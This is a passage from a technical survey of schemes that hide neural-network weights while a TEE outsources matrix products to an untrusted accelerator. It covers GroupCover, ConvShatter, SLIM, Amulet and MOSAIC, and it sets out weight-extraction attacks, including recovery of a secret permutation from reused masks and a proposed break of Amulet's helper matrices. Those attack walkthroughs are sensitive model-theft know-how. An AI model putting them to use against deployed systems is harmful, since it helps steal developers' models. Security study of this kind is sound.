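The security claim is based on experiments, in which GroupCover protected models about as well as the black-box baseline, with negligible loss of accuracy. *MirageNet* reports a similar result from a separate test: surrogates built against GroupCover averaged 1.14 times the baseline, compared with 2.60 times for unprotected models. Neither result covers an attacker who knows that the filters are mixed in groups and tries to separate them.

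GroupCover may be vulnerable because it groups filters by the distance between their weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights very little, so an attacker could calculate nearly the same distances from the public base model and guess the groups. Finding the mix would then only require fitting four unknown coefficients to the 576 weights of each exposed filter. Undoing the estimated mix would give approximate private filters, although any mask on top of the mix would make the attack harder. No published attack seems to have tried this.

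### ConvShatter: the same mask on every filter

ConvShatter, the scheme in *MirageNet*, protects convolutional layers by subtracting a secret combination of extra filters from the real ones. The developer prepares each layer in four steps:

1. Shuffle the input channels, using the same order for every filter.
2. Draw a small number of extra filters. Some of them will form the mask and the rest are decoys.
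3. Draw one secret list of coefficients, and use it to add up the extra filters that form the mask.
4. Subtract this sum from every filter in the layer, and give the accelerator both the masked filters and the extra ones.

During inference, the TEE adds a mask to the input, and the accelerator applies all the filters to it. The TEE combines the outputs of the extra filters once, using the secret coefficients, and adds the result to the output of every masked filter. It then removes the effect of the input mask and restores the order of the channels. The TEE stores only the coefficients, the shuffled orders and the prepared unmasking values.

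Restoration is fast because every filter has the same mask, but this also makes the mask easy to remove. Suppose the filters are (3, 4) and (1, 2) and the combined mask is (5, 1). Subtracting the mask gives (−2, 3) and (−4, 1), which the accelerator holds. Their difference is (2, 2), the same as the difference between the true filters. An attacker can subtract the average of the layer's exposed filters from each one, do the same to the public model's filters, and compare the two sets without knowing the mask.

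The shuffled input channels are a bigger obstacle, because the attacker would be computing cosines between mismatched entries. The first layer of an image network usually has only three input channels, so the attacker could try all six orders. Deeper layers have hundreds, and the attacker would first have to match them to the public model's channels, perhaps by comparing how large each channel's weights are across the layer.

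*MirageNet* also gives a more general formula in which each filter has its own coefficients, and so its own mask. The accelerator would still hold the extra filters that make up those masks, so an attacker could remove the space these filters span, as ArrowRevelio does, without estimating it.

The two published algorithms are inconsistent about the input mask. The offline algorithm draws a single mask and prepares unmasking values for it. The online algorithm draws a new mask for each input but subtracts the prepared values, which would give wrong results. Reusing the offline mask for every input would give correct results, but the accelerator could then subtract one masked input from another.

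The tests covered AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16 on three image datasets and gave the attacker up to 10% of the training data. Accuracy matched the original model's to two decimal places in all twelve combinations. The surrogates averaged only 0.56 times the black-box baseline. An attacker could have done much better by ignoring the masked weights, so this result mainly shows that the attack was unsuited to the scheme. The paper is also a draft, and its summary gives a 16% reduction in overhead next to a reminder to replace it with the concrete value.

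### Sparse mixing on one side

Zhou and colleagues designed their mixing transformations after Collapse had defeated every combination of the four older ones. The simpler of the two uses the matrix

M = P₁D₁ + P₂D₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are permutations and D₁ and D₂ are scalings. Each exposed column is then the sum of two true columns, each multiplied by its own secret number.

The TEE restores the output by applying M⁻¹, which has the same form. The TEE shuffles and scales the accelerator's results in two different ways and adds the two versions, using two multiplications per output value. At width 768, this takes 1,536 multiplications per input row, compared with 589,824 for the layer.

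Keeping the inverse this sparse limits how far the mixing can spread. If column A mixes with B, B with C, and C with A, restoring any one of them requires all three outputs. If restoration uses only two outputs per column, the columns have to mix in separate pairs, as in the example at the start of this section.

An attacker with the public base model could probably undo this transformation when the TEE uses it alone. Unrelated columns of a real layer are nearly perpendicular, so an equal mix of two columns has a cosine of about 0.7 with each of them and close to zero with every other column. ArrowMatch would only need to find the two best matches instead of one, then fit two coefficients.

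### Mixing on both sides

The stronger transformation mixes the rows of W as well. The TEE draws two mixing matrices, M_X and M_W, and uses them like this:

- The input x becomes x̃ = xM_X.
- The accelerator holds W̃ = M_X⁻¹WM_W.
- The accelerator returns x̃W̃ = xWM_W, because M_X and its inverse cancel.
- The TEE multiplies the result by M_W⁻¹ to get xW.

In the example, mixing the columns gave (4, 6) and (7, 10). Suppose M_X leaves the first input unchanged and adds it to the second, so x̃ = (2, 3). The TEE compensates by subtracting the second row of the mixed weights from the first, which turns the columns into (−2, 6) and (−3, 10). The accelerator computes 2·(−2) + 3·6 = 14 and 2·(−3) + 3·10 = 24, the same results as before.

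An exposed weight now combines up to four true weights, from two rows and two columns. Comparing directions no longer works, because the entries of an exposed column do not line up with those of a public one. The full scheme also adds a sparse mask and a low-rank mask before mixing:

W̃ = M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this formula covers every practical combination of their six transformations, but the proof does not show how hard the formula is to break. In their prototype, the scheme took about as long as ArrowCloak, with one exchange between the TEE and the accelerator per linear layer. The only extra work is disguising the input.

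They tested the scheme against Collapse without adapting the attack. These are the surrogates' accuracies in six of the tests:

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Collapse against the new scheme | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 90.44% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 84.67% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 93.16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 84.38% |
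| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 91.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 94.14% |

On average, the surrogates reached 1.00 times the baseline, compared with 1.46 times for the best earlier scheme. This average makes the defense look better than it is, because an attacker can always fall back on the public model, so scores below the baseline, such as ViT-Base's, should not offset scores above it. On SST-2, the Qwen surrogate was almost 16 points above the baseline. The masked weights may have helped the attacker, or the gap may be random variation, since a baseline of 51% on a two-way task is close to guessing.

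Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim universal security for the scheme. Collapse relies on a one-to-one match between columns, which mixing removes, so its failure here is unsurprising.

An adapted attack would look for mixing matrices M_X and M_W that make M_XW̃ close to W₀M_W, where W₀ is the public base model. At width 768, the two matrices contain only 3,072 secret numbers, and the public model gives 589,824 approximate equations, in principle more than enough to determine them. The equations are easy to solve once the attacker knows which rows and which columns mix. The hard part is finding the row and column pairings at the same time under the added masks, and there seems to be no published method for it.

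### SLIM: repeated mixing with reflections

Sparse mixing hides each column behind only one other. *SLIM*, a scheme for language models that Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, spreads the mixing further by repeating it. This method, called T-Way Mixing, alternates random permutations with block-diagonal Householder matrices.

A Householder matrix has the form I − 2uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and u is a unit column vector. Multiplying a row of numbers by this matrix reflects the row across the hyperplane perpendicular to u. This takes about two multiplications per number, and doing it again restores the original row. The block-diagonal version divides the row into small blocks and reflects each one with its own Householder matrix.

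One round mixes only the columns within a block. Shuffling the columns and mixing again combines columns from different blocks. With blocks of eight, for example, an exposed column could be a mixture of 8 true columns after one round, 64 after two and 512 after three. At width 768, three rounds would take about 4,600 multiplications per input row, less than 1% of the layer's work.

SLIM also reduces the number of exchanges. The TEE prepares consecutive masked layers so that each accepts the transformed output of the previous one, and restoration can wait until after the last layer. Wang and colleagues report that SLIM preserves the model's outputs and resists theft in their evaluations.

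The weakness of reflections and permutations is that they preserve lengths and angles. If the TEE applied them only to the columns, the length of every row of W and the angle between any two rows would stay visible. An attacker with the public base model could then estimate the whole transformation in one calculation by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Transforming both rows and columns prevents this, but W̃ still has the same singular values as W, which measure the strengths of its components. A scheme that used only reflections and permutations would therefore need evidence that a public model with nearly the same components does not help the attacker.

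### Amulet: two exchanges for the whole network

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to the entire network. The TEE handles only the input and the final output, so it exchanges data with the accelerator twice per inference, however many layers there are. Amulet can use dense mixing matrices because the TEE never has to undo them between layers.

For each layer i, the TEE draws a dense random matrix Qᵢ and gives the accelerator

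W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ.

The input X, with one row per image or token, is masked as PXQ₀, where P is a random matrix that the TEE replaces for every inference. The accelerator multiplies this by W̃₁ to get PXW₁Q₁, and the next layer's masked weights cancel Q₁. The TEE also subtracts a one-time mask T from the input, and the accelerator removes its effect after the first layer by adding a value that the TEE prepared. At the end, the TEE removes P and the last Q and returns, for example, only the predicted label.

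### Activation functions on mixed values

Dense mixing does not survive an activation function. Before each one, the accelerator has to replace the mix with a shuffle, which ReLU leaves intact. The TEE supplies two helper matrices for this:

M₁ = π₃(π₁P⁻¹ ⊗ R₁) and M₂ = (Qᵢ⁻¹π₂ ⊗ R₃)π₄.

The symbols π₁ to π₄ are random permutations, and R₁ and R₃ are random matrices of positive numbers. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with a copy of B multiplied by that entry. The accelerator expands the masked values with another random matrix, R₂, and multiplies the result by M₁ and M₂. This cancels P and Qᵢ and leaves the true values in shuffled order, each multiplied by various positive numbers. The accelerator applies ReLU, then uses the inverses of the helpers to restore the dense mask.

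GELU, the smoother activation function in BERT and GPT-2, needs a variant of this method because scaling its input does not scale its output by the same factor. In attention, Amulet shuffles the tokens, which works because softmax then gives the same outputs in the shuffled order. The accelerator therefore has the true attention scores, but in a secret order.

Mao and colleagues tested twelve networks, from AlexNet to GPT2-XL, on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super. None of the predicted labels changed. Rounding errors grew with the model's size and reached 0.017 in the outputs of GPT2-XL, but adding a normalization step at the end reduced them to less than a millionth.

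The helper matrices increased the size of ResNet-18 from 43 to 56 MB and of ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB. The TEE also has to prepare new helpers and input masks for every inference, which took 0.72 seconds for GPT-2 Small. A language model runs once for each token it generates, so 200 tokens could require more than two minutes of preparation.

### Where Amulet's proofs stop

Mao and colleagues present theorems for the input, the linear layers and the nonlinear layers. Each states that the data visible to the accelerator has zero mutual information with the secret, so it doesn't make any possible value of the secret more or less likely. If this held for the whole network, Amulet would hide the weights as completely as a one-time mask hides an input.

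The theorem for linear layers covers only the masked weights and masked inputs. The theorem for nonlinear layers includes the helper matrices, but it is about the secrecy of the layer's input, not the weights. No theorem covers the masked weights and the helper matrices together, although the accelerator holds both.

Mao and colleagues use a standard theorem about running secure protocols one after another to extend the result to the whole network. Such theorems require each protocol to use independent secrets. Here, the same Qᵢ masks the weights of layer i, the weights of the next layer and the values that pass through the activation function between them, and it does not change between runs.

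The helper M₂ reveals Qᵢ⁻¹ almost directly. Suppose Qᵢ⁻¹ has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 5), and R₃ has the columns (2, 7) and (1, 4). The Kronecker product multiplies every column of Qᵢ⁻¹ by every column of R₃, so the accelerator holds these four columns in shuffled order:

| Column of M₂ | First and third entries | Ratio of the first two entries |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 7, 4, 14) | (2, 4) | 2:7 |
| (1, 4, 2, 8) | (1, 2) | 1:4 |
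| (6, 21, 10, 35) | (6, 10) | 2:7 |
| (3, 12, 5, 20) | (3, 5) | 1:4 |

The first and third entries always form a multiple of a column of Qᵢ⁻¹. The attacker can use the ratio to determine which multiples belong together. For example, the two columns with the ratio 2:7 give (2, 4) and (6, 10), which are the columns of Qᵢ⁻¹ multiplied by 2. The attacker then knows the whole matrix except for the order of its columns and one overall scale factor. Recovering Qᵢ is even simpler for GELU, because one of the helpers contains the rows of Qᵢ itself, shuffled among rows of zeros.

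Multiplying W̃ᵢ by this matrix cancels the mask on its right. The helper from the previous activation function gives Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ in the same way, and the inverse of that matrix cancels the mask on the left. This leaves the true weight matrix with its rows and columns shuffled, scaled by one overall factor. The shuffling doesn't change the function the network computes, because neighboring layers end up with their hidden values in the same order.

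An attacker could therefore recover every layer between two activation functions from a single run, without a public model or labeled data. To recover the first layer, the attacker would need some known inputs and would have to solve a system of linear equations. To recover the last layer, they would probably need to train on the model's answers, since that layer's output mask never leaves the TEE. The mask around a transformer's attention blocks would need separate work.

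This attack follows from the published formulas, and nobody seems to have tested it on a working copy of Amulet. A different implementation might not expose the helpers in this form. But the flaw is in the design, because the accelerator must be able to remove the dense mask before each activation function without the TEE.

Each theorem is also too strong on its own. Multiplying by invertible matrices never changes a matrix's rank, so an all-zero input to a hidden layer stays all zeros under any P and Q. The proofs assume uniformly random invertible matrices, while Amulet draws the matrix entries as fractions between −1 and 1. As with Slalom's masks, a uniform distribution over all possible values needs a finite field.

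Mao and colleagues also found that the distribution of the masked weights was very different from that of the original ones. This is evidence that attacks relying on such statistics would fail, but not that an attack using the helpers would.

### MOSAIC: masks based on a hardness assumption

MOSAIC, which James Hsin-yu Chiang, Sheila Zingg, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Capkun released on July 31, 2026, relies on cryptography instead of mixing. According to zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic systems, MOSAIC outsources a 70-billion-parameter transformer's matrix multiplications in masked form and bases its security on Learning with Errors (LWE) and learning parity with noise, two problems introduced earlier with ArrowCloak and trapdoored matrices.

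A mask based on LWE generally has the form R = AS + E, where A and S are thin matrices whose product is a low-rank mask and E holds small random errors. If the hardness assumption holds at the chosen sizes, an attacker cannot find any direction, group or shared space in W + R.

After the TEE subtracts the low-rank part, the only remaining error is the small term xE. The result is approximate unless the TEE removes this term too. With learning parity with noise, the errors are few enough for the TEE to remove them exactly.

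Masks of this kind suit large models because the thin matrices need hundreds of columns or more to be secure, however wide the layer is. With 1,024 columns, unmasking a layer 8,192 wide would take 16.8 million multiplications, a quarter of the 67.1 million in the layer. At BERT-Base's width of 768, unmasking would take more multiplications than the layer.

zkSecurity's short summary gives no speed for MOSAIC. It says that accuracy matched that of the unprotected model, in the usual 16-bit format, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A commenter on the summary objected that one benchmark reveals little about how approximation errors build up when a model writes long texts. HumanEval's answers are only a few lines long, so this objection is reasonable.

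MOSAIC's security claim is better founded than those of the mixing schemes, because it rests on two hardness problems that researchers have studied for decades. Chiang and colleagues also know how such claims go wrong, since they found a fault in ArrowCloak's LWE-based security argument. The claim still depends on their reduction running in the right direction and on the sizes they chose, and independent researchers have had only four months to check either.

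### Reported speeds and published attacks

The speeds reported for the mixing schemes are hard to compare because each paper uses a different reference point:

| Scheme | Exchanges between TEE and accelerator | Reported speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupCover | One per linear layer | 19% overhead | Unprotected model |
| ConvShatter | One per protected layer | 71% of the throughput | Plain pipeline of TEE and GPU |
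| Two-sided mixing | One per linear layer | About the same | ArrowCloak |
| SLIM | Fewer than one per linear layer | Up to 13.80 times as fast | Earlier schemes that disguise weights |
| Amulet | Two per inference | 2.8 to 4.8 times the latency | Unprotected model on the GPU |

The figure for GroupCover also depends on who measured it. In *MirageNet*'s tests, it reached 56% of the plain pipeline's throughput, so each image took nearly 80% longer. On AlexNet with CIFAR-10, the plain pipeline processed 7,975 images per second, ConvShatter 5,860 and GroupCover 4,560.

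Amulet was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the whole network in the TEE, and 1.5 to 3 times as fast as TSQP and TEESlice. Its advantage over running activation functions in the TEE shrinks as the inputs grow, because the accelerator has to multiply by larger helper matrices.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack on any of the six schemes in this section. This is only weak evidence that they are secure, because five of them are about a year old or newer, and the attacks on ShadowNet and ArrowCloak came only after other researchers had studied those designs closely.

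## Reusing a small set of precomputed masks

Most schemes that disguise the weights also apply a one-time mask m to the values that enter each layer. The TEE needs the product mW to unmask each result, and computing it for every mask takes a lot of computation. To reduce this work, a scheme can compute a few masks and their products once, at startup, and mix them at random for every new input. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this can expose every weight in the model.

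### What the shortcut saves

The TEE stores K random masks, n₁ to n_K, and their products with W. For each input it draws K random coefficients and computes

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + α₂(n₂W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

Mixing the stored products in the same way as the masks gives exactly mW for the mixed mask m, as with the subset sums in *Slalom at the Carnival*. Every input gets a different mask, and the TEE never has to use W again.

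Saini and colleagues calculated the savings for LLaMA-3 8B. In each of its 32 layers, the matrix at the end of the feed-forward block has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. It takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers, which finite-field arithmetic needs. Ten stored masks and their products with the matrix take up about 0.7 MB. Using the stored masks cuts the time to produce mW from 70 milliseconds per layer to 0.23 milliseconds.

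They also timed the whole protected model with a single-threaded program in an SGX enclave. After a 128-token prompt, the first token of the reply took 187 seconds when the TEE computed every product directly and 3.61 seconds with the shortcut. With eight prompts at a time, the speed was 0.5 tokens per second with the direct method and 18.6 with the shortcut. More threads would speed up both versions, but the direct method would still need over 300 times as many multiplications for each mask.

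A small TEE cannot store many masks. Each mask and its product take about 2.3 MB across the 32 layers, so 56 such pairs fill 128 MB of secure memory.

### Ten stored masks can hide only ten inputs

Every mask is a weighted sum of the same K rows, so all the masks lie in one K-dimensional subspace. With K = 10, this is a 10-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space.

The first ten masks are as good as fresh ones, because ten random mixtures of ten random rows are independent random rows unless the mixtures are linearly dependent. The chance of that is about one in two billion with the prime that Saini and colleagues used. Otherwise, the eleventh mask is always a weighted sum of the first ten. Replacing the stored set after every ten uses would be safe, but it would save no computation, because the TEE would have to compute ten products for every ten masks. A 128-token prompt uses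 128 masks in every layer, more than twice the 56 that fit in a small TEE.

Anyone who knows the subspace can cancel the mask by taking certain weighted sums of the entries. With K = 10, there are 14,326 independent sums that do this. The public masks of *Slalom at the Carnival* have the same weakness, as *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

An attacker could easily learn the subspace by running the same prompt eleven times and subtracting the first masked input from each of the other ten. The true values cancel, and the ten differences almost certainly span the whole subspace.

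### Recovering a secret permutation

Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the weights of a transformer protected by permutation. Their target follows the design that Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, proposed for language models on users' devices. The accelerator holds each layer's matrices with their rows or columns in a secret order. In the feed-forward block, it computes the activations a in the clear and passes them to the TEE. The TEE adds a mask, puts the result in the secret order ρ and returns

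y = (a + m)ρ.

The accelerator multiplies y by the shuffled matrix, which gives (a + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW. Without the mask m, an attacker could compare a with its shuffled copy and work out the shuffled order.

Take a layer with three inputs and one stored mask, (2, 5, 7). Suppose the secret order moves the first entry to the end, so that the shuffled mask is (5, 7, 2). The attacker controls the accelerator and can pass the TEE any activations:

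1. **Learning the subspace.** The attacker passes (0, 0, 0). The TEE draws the coefficient 3 and returns (15, 21, 6). Every shuffled mask must therefore be a multiple of (5, 7, 2).
2. **Building a filter.** For any multiple of (5, 7, 2), both 7 × first − 5 × second and 2 × second − 7 × third are zero. The attacker can use these two sums to cancel any mask.
3. **Finding an entry.** The attacker passes (1, 0, 0). The TEE draws the coefficient 4 and returns (20, 28, 9), for which the two sums are 0 and −7.

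The attacker compares this result with the sums for a 1 in each possible place:

| Place of the 1 after shuffling | 7 × first − 5 × second | 2 × second − 7 × third |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 |
| Second | −5 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | −7 |

The first entry has moved to the third place. Passing (0, 1, 0) locates the second entry in the same way.

In a real layer, the attacker passes zeros at least K times to get a basis for the subspace, then builds a filter matrix C for which mρC is zero for every mask. Passing a row eⱼ, which has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, and applying the filter gives

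yC = eⱼρC + mρC = eⱼρC.

This is one row of C, and its row number is the new position of entry j. Saini and colleagues write the filter as C = I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the masks' subspace. That formula works for real numbers, and in a finite field the attacker can find an equivalent filter by solving linear equations.

The TEE also shuffles the layer's output to match the next layer's matrices. To find the order of this shuffle, the attacker returns chosen values to the TEE in place of the true product. The TEE subtracts mW from them, but mW is a mixture of K stored products, so the same kind of filter removes it. The attacker can then use the order to put the rows of W back in place. Working through the layers in turn gives the exact weights of the whole model.

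Saini and colleagues send one query per entry, or 14,336 for this layer, but far fewer are enough. In the small example, suppose the attacker has located only the first entry and now passes (1, 2, 3). The TEE draws the coefficient 6 and returns (32, 45, 13). The third place holds the first entry, 1, so the mask there is 12 and the whole mask is (30, 42, 12). Subtracting it leaves (2, 3, 1), which shows the complete order. With ten stored masks, the attacker would need ten queries of zeros, ten to locate ten entries and one more to read the rest. Each query is one token's row of activations, and a TEE that limited the number of suspicious queries would have to stop the attacker before the 21st.

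### How fast the attack runs

Saini and colleagues ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol with K = 10, using a single-threaded program. These are the times to recover one layer's secret order:

| Model whose dimensions they used | Entries to locate | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
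| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

The time grows slightly faster than the square of the layer's width. At these rates, recovering this order would take a little over three hours for all 32 layers of the 8B model and about nine days for all 126 layers of the 405B model. The linear algebra is easy to run in parallel, so an attacker with many processors could be much faster.

The attacker does not need to know K in advance. They collect masks one at a time and compute the rank of the collection, which rises with each new mask until it reaches K and then stays there. In the tests, the attack failed completely with fewer than K samples and always succeeded with K or more.

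They also tried two simple countermeasures. The first builds each mask from a random selection of the stored ones, but the masks still lie in the same subspace, so the attacker only needs more samples to cover it. The second raises K, which slowed the attack proportionally but never stopped it.

The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B matched the original's score of 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer needed the TEE.

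Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse, this attack needs no public base model. It therefore also works on models that a company trained from scratch, which are the models permutation otherwise protects best.

### What TransLinkGuard specifies

The published TransLinkGuard design has no fixed set of masks. Li and colleagues call m a one-time mask and write that either the model's provider or the TEE can compute its product with W offline. If every mask is fresh, an attacker who passes zeros gets back a uniformly random row and learns nothing. Saini and colleagues therefore call their target a "TLG-like system" and argue that the limits of a TEE would push any practical version toward reusing a small set of precomputed masks.

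Saini and colleagues' argument is plausible. Li and colleagues report that the TEE does less than 0.1% of the model's operations, but that excludes preparing the masks. For the 128 tokens in their LLaMA2-7B test, computing the products would take about a fifth as many operations as running the whole model, so keeping the TEE's work near the reported figure would require some shortcut. Still, the attack breaks one way of building TransLinkGuard, not the design itself, and Saini and colleagues did not test it on a deployed product. They cite Soter, TSQP and Tempo as systems that explicitly store a fixed set. Soter and TSQP use theirs for the hidden test inputs that check the accelerator's work.

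The assumption that the attacker can choose the activations is easier to defend, because in the published design the accelerator computes them and the TEE masks whatever values it receives. Li and colleagues' threat model covers an attacker who inspects the accelerator and does not mention tampering, but an attacker who only observes could probably still succeed. Repeated prompts reveal the subspace, as described above, and the attacker could then record the plain and masked activations for about 14,000 tokens of ordinary text and solve linear equations for the order.

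### Where fresh masks could come from

The alternatives to the shortcut differ in what they cost. These estimates are for the same matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B:

| Source of masks | What it takes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stored set | About 2.3 MB of secure memory per mask | The masks still lie in a subspace |
| Fresh masks made by the TEE in advance | Over 2 seconds of work and 0.5 MB of storage per token | The supply can run out |
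| Fresh masks from the developer's server | A download of 0.5 MB per token | The device depends on a network |
| Sparse secrets and a public matrix | At least 224 MB of secure memory per layer | Too large for small TEEs |

More secure memory does not make the stored set practical. At about K = 3,200, mixing the stored rows takes as many multiplications as computing mW directly, and the masks still leave more than 11,000 of the 14,336 directions uncovered. A set large enough to cover them all would take up over 30 GB, compared with 7 GB for the matrices themselves. Server TEEs have enough memory to hold the matrices and compute every product directly, but this would still take 70 milliseconds per layer.

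Making fresh masks in advance, as Slalom does, is secure and needs no new cryptography, but steady use exhausts the supply, as Bruhns and colleagues noted. At just over two seconds per token, a device idle for eight hours could prepare masks for about 13,000 tokens, counting both prompts and replies. That might be enough for a personal assistant but not for an office server. The stored products would take almost 7 GB, which the TEE could encrypt and keep on disk.

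A trusted server could compute the products much faster on its own GPUs and send them to the TEE in batches. The server and the TEE could both generate the masks from a shared secret seed, so the server would send only the products. The masks do not depend on the user's text, so the text can stay on the device. Saini and colleagues object that the system would depend on the network's availability and speed. A device could download products overnight, but it would stop working when they ran out. The developer would also do about a quarter of the multiplications needed to run the model, for every token on every customer's device.

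*Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025), part of the work on trapdoored matrices described earlier, keeps the stored set but adds fresh randomness to each mask. Each mask is m = rL + s, where L holds the stored rows, r is a row of random coefficients and s is a new random row with few nonzero entries. The TEE computes mW as r(LW) + sW, and sW uses only the rows of W that match nonzero entries of s. If learning parity with noise is hard at the chosen sizes, the masks look random even to someone who knows L.

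This does not work with only a few stored rows. With K = 10 and 1% of the entries of s nonzero, any ten entries of the mask have a 90% chance of being free of noise. An attacker could use them to solve for r and remove most of the mask. K has to be in the thousands for a layer this wide. With 1,434 stored rows, a tenth of the layer's width, and 5% of the entries of s nonzero, an attacker would need about 2^106 guesses to find a noise-free set of entries. The TEE would then do about half as many multiplications as it would to compute mW directly, so the method saves much less than the original shortcut.

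Merbaum and colleagues' system, Maverick, uses masks of a related form, m = sP, where P is a public matrix with at least as many rows as the mask has entries. An untrusted machine can compute PW once, and anyone can check it. For each mask, the TEE then adds up the few rows of PW that the secret s selects, each multiplied by a random number. For a square matrix 16,384 wide, masking, unmasking and checking took the trusted side 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for computing the product.

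PW is at least as large as W, and Merbaum and colleagues call its storage a key bottleneck. The TEE can't simply keep PW in ordinary memory, because the device's owner would see which rows the TEE read and learn where s is nonzero. Maverick is designed for public weights, so it hides only the inputs. The same masks should work with shuffled weights, because the TEE needs only their product with the matrix that the accelerator holds.

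Maverick can also prepare masks ahead of time. Merbaum and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B with H200 GPUs, using one untrusted GPU. The trusted side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 43 milliseconds for MOSAIC, which also hides the weights. But the Maverick figure excludes the time to prepare the masks, while MOSAIC makes its masks during the request.

A TEE could also prepare its masks in bulk as the rows of a trapdoored matrix, as described earlier. With the construction in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, the TEE would apply each secret step to both the masks and their products. If, for illustration, 200,000 steps were enough for security, preparing 14,336 masks would take about 260,000 multiplications per mask instead of 58.7 million. The TEE would need about a gigabyte of working memory.

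## Checking that the accelerator computed correctly

The attack on stored masks worked partly because the TEE did not check the values the accelerator returned. A TEE can check such values, and for matrix products the check takes far less work than computing the product.

### What tampering can do

An attacker who controls the accelerator can change a model's answers. Saini and colleagues mention subtle changes that get a request past a safety filter or make a classifier err in a chosen way, and they say that even another, unprivileged user of the same machine might manage this. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) points out that a cloud provider could also save money by secretly running a cheaper model. On a customer's own device, the person who controls the accelerator is often the one who would receive the wrong answers, so tampering matters mainly when someone else relies on the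 results or when it helps to steal the model.

Checking the accelerator's results can help protect hidden values because a one-time mask does not stop an attacker from shifting them. Suppose a layer's true first output is 41 and the next step is ReLU. The attacker subtracts a number t from the masked result before returning it. The TEE removes the mask, gets 41 − t and applies ReLU. As t rises from 0 to 41, the model's final scores keep changing. Beyond 41, ReLU gives 0 and the scores stop changing. By repeatedly halving the range, the attacker can find this point, and so the hidden value, in about 24 queries under Slalom's 24-bit prime.

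This method is slow because an attacker who knows the inputs to a layer 768 wide needs 589,824 hidden outputs, or about 14 million queries, to solve for it. An attacker can usually learn much more from the masked weights with much less effort. ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all start from the copy of W̃ in the accelerator's memory and never alter a result, so checking results cannot detect them. Assuming that the accelerator follows the protocol makes an attack more convincing, because an attacker who can tamper can also just observe, but it weakens the case for a defense because tampering goes untested.

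### Freivalds' check

The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a fast randomized test for matrix products in 1977. Suppose the accelerator returns y and claims that y = xW. The TEE picks a secret random column s and multiplies both sides by it:

ys = (xW)s = x(Ws).

Each side is a single number. If y is correct, the two numbers always match, so the test never rejects a correct result.

Take the weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (7, 4), whose first column is the (2, 7) of the earlier examples. For x = (3, 5), the true output is (41, 23). Let the secret be s = (1, 2). Then Ws = (2·1 + 1·2, 7·1 + 4·2) = (4, 15), and x(Ws) = 3·4 + 5·15 = 87. The TEE compares this with ys for whatever the accelerator returns:

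| Returned result | ys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (41, 23), correct | 41 + 2·23 = 87 | Accepted |
| (41, 24), false | 41 + 2·24 = 89 | Rejected |
| (43, 22), false | 43 + 2·22 = 87 | Accepted |

The last result passes because its error, (2, −1), gives zero when multiplied by s. An attacker who knows s can always find such an error, so s has to stay inside the TEE.

Suppose an attacker who does not know s returns a result with error e, where at least one entry of e is nonzero. The result passes only if es = 0. Once the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies the nonzero error makes es zero. If the TEE drew that entry from N equally likely values, the false result passes with probability at most 1/N. For example, with arithmetic modulo 101, the error (2, −1) passes for 101 of the 10,201 possible secrets, or one in 101.

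Slalom draws the entries of s from about 2^20 values and repeats the check with a second secret column, so a wrong result passes with probability about 2^−40 per layer. A single check could not reach this level because the field has fewer than 2^24 elements. Small entries also keep the products below 2^43, so the TEE can add about a thousand of them in 64-bit floating point before reducing the sum modulo p. For a network of 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance that any wrong result passes at less than one in 22 billion.

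### Storing Ws

Freivalds' check saves no computation on a single input if the TEE computes Ws each time, because that takes as many multiplications as xW. Slalom therefore computes Ws once, before any input arrives, and keeps it in the TEE with s. Each check then takes one multiplication per element of the input and one per element of the output. At BERT-Base's width of 768, two repetitions take 3,072 multiplications, 192 times fewer than the layer takes.

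The stored columns are also much smaller than the weights. If Slalom uses the same s for every layer, the TEE only has to hold as many numbers as the layers have inputs. For VGG16, each secret column then takes 36 MB, compared with 550 MB for the weights.

A TEE that has no room for stored columns can check several inputs together. It multiplies a batch of input rows by a random row of coefficients, which merges them into one row, and then multiplies that row by W. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is one product with W instead of 1,000. But the TEE has to read the whole weight matrix to check each batch, which was slow in the small enclaves of 2018. The same approach works for attention products, where both matrices depend on the user's text. With 1,000 tokens and 64 values per token, one attention product takes 64 million multiplications, and checking it takes about 1.1 million.

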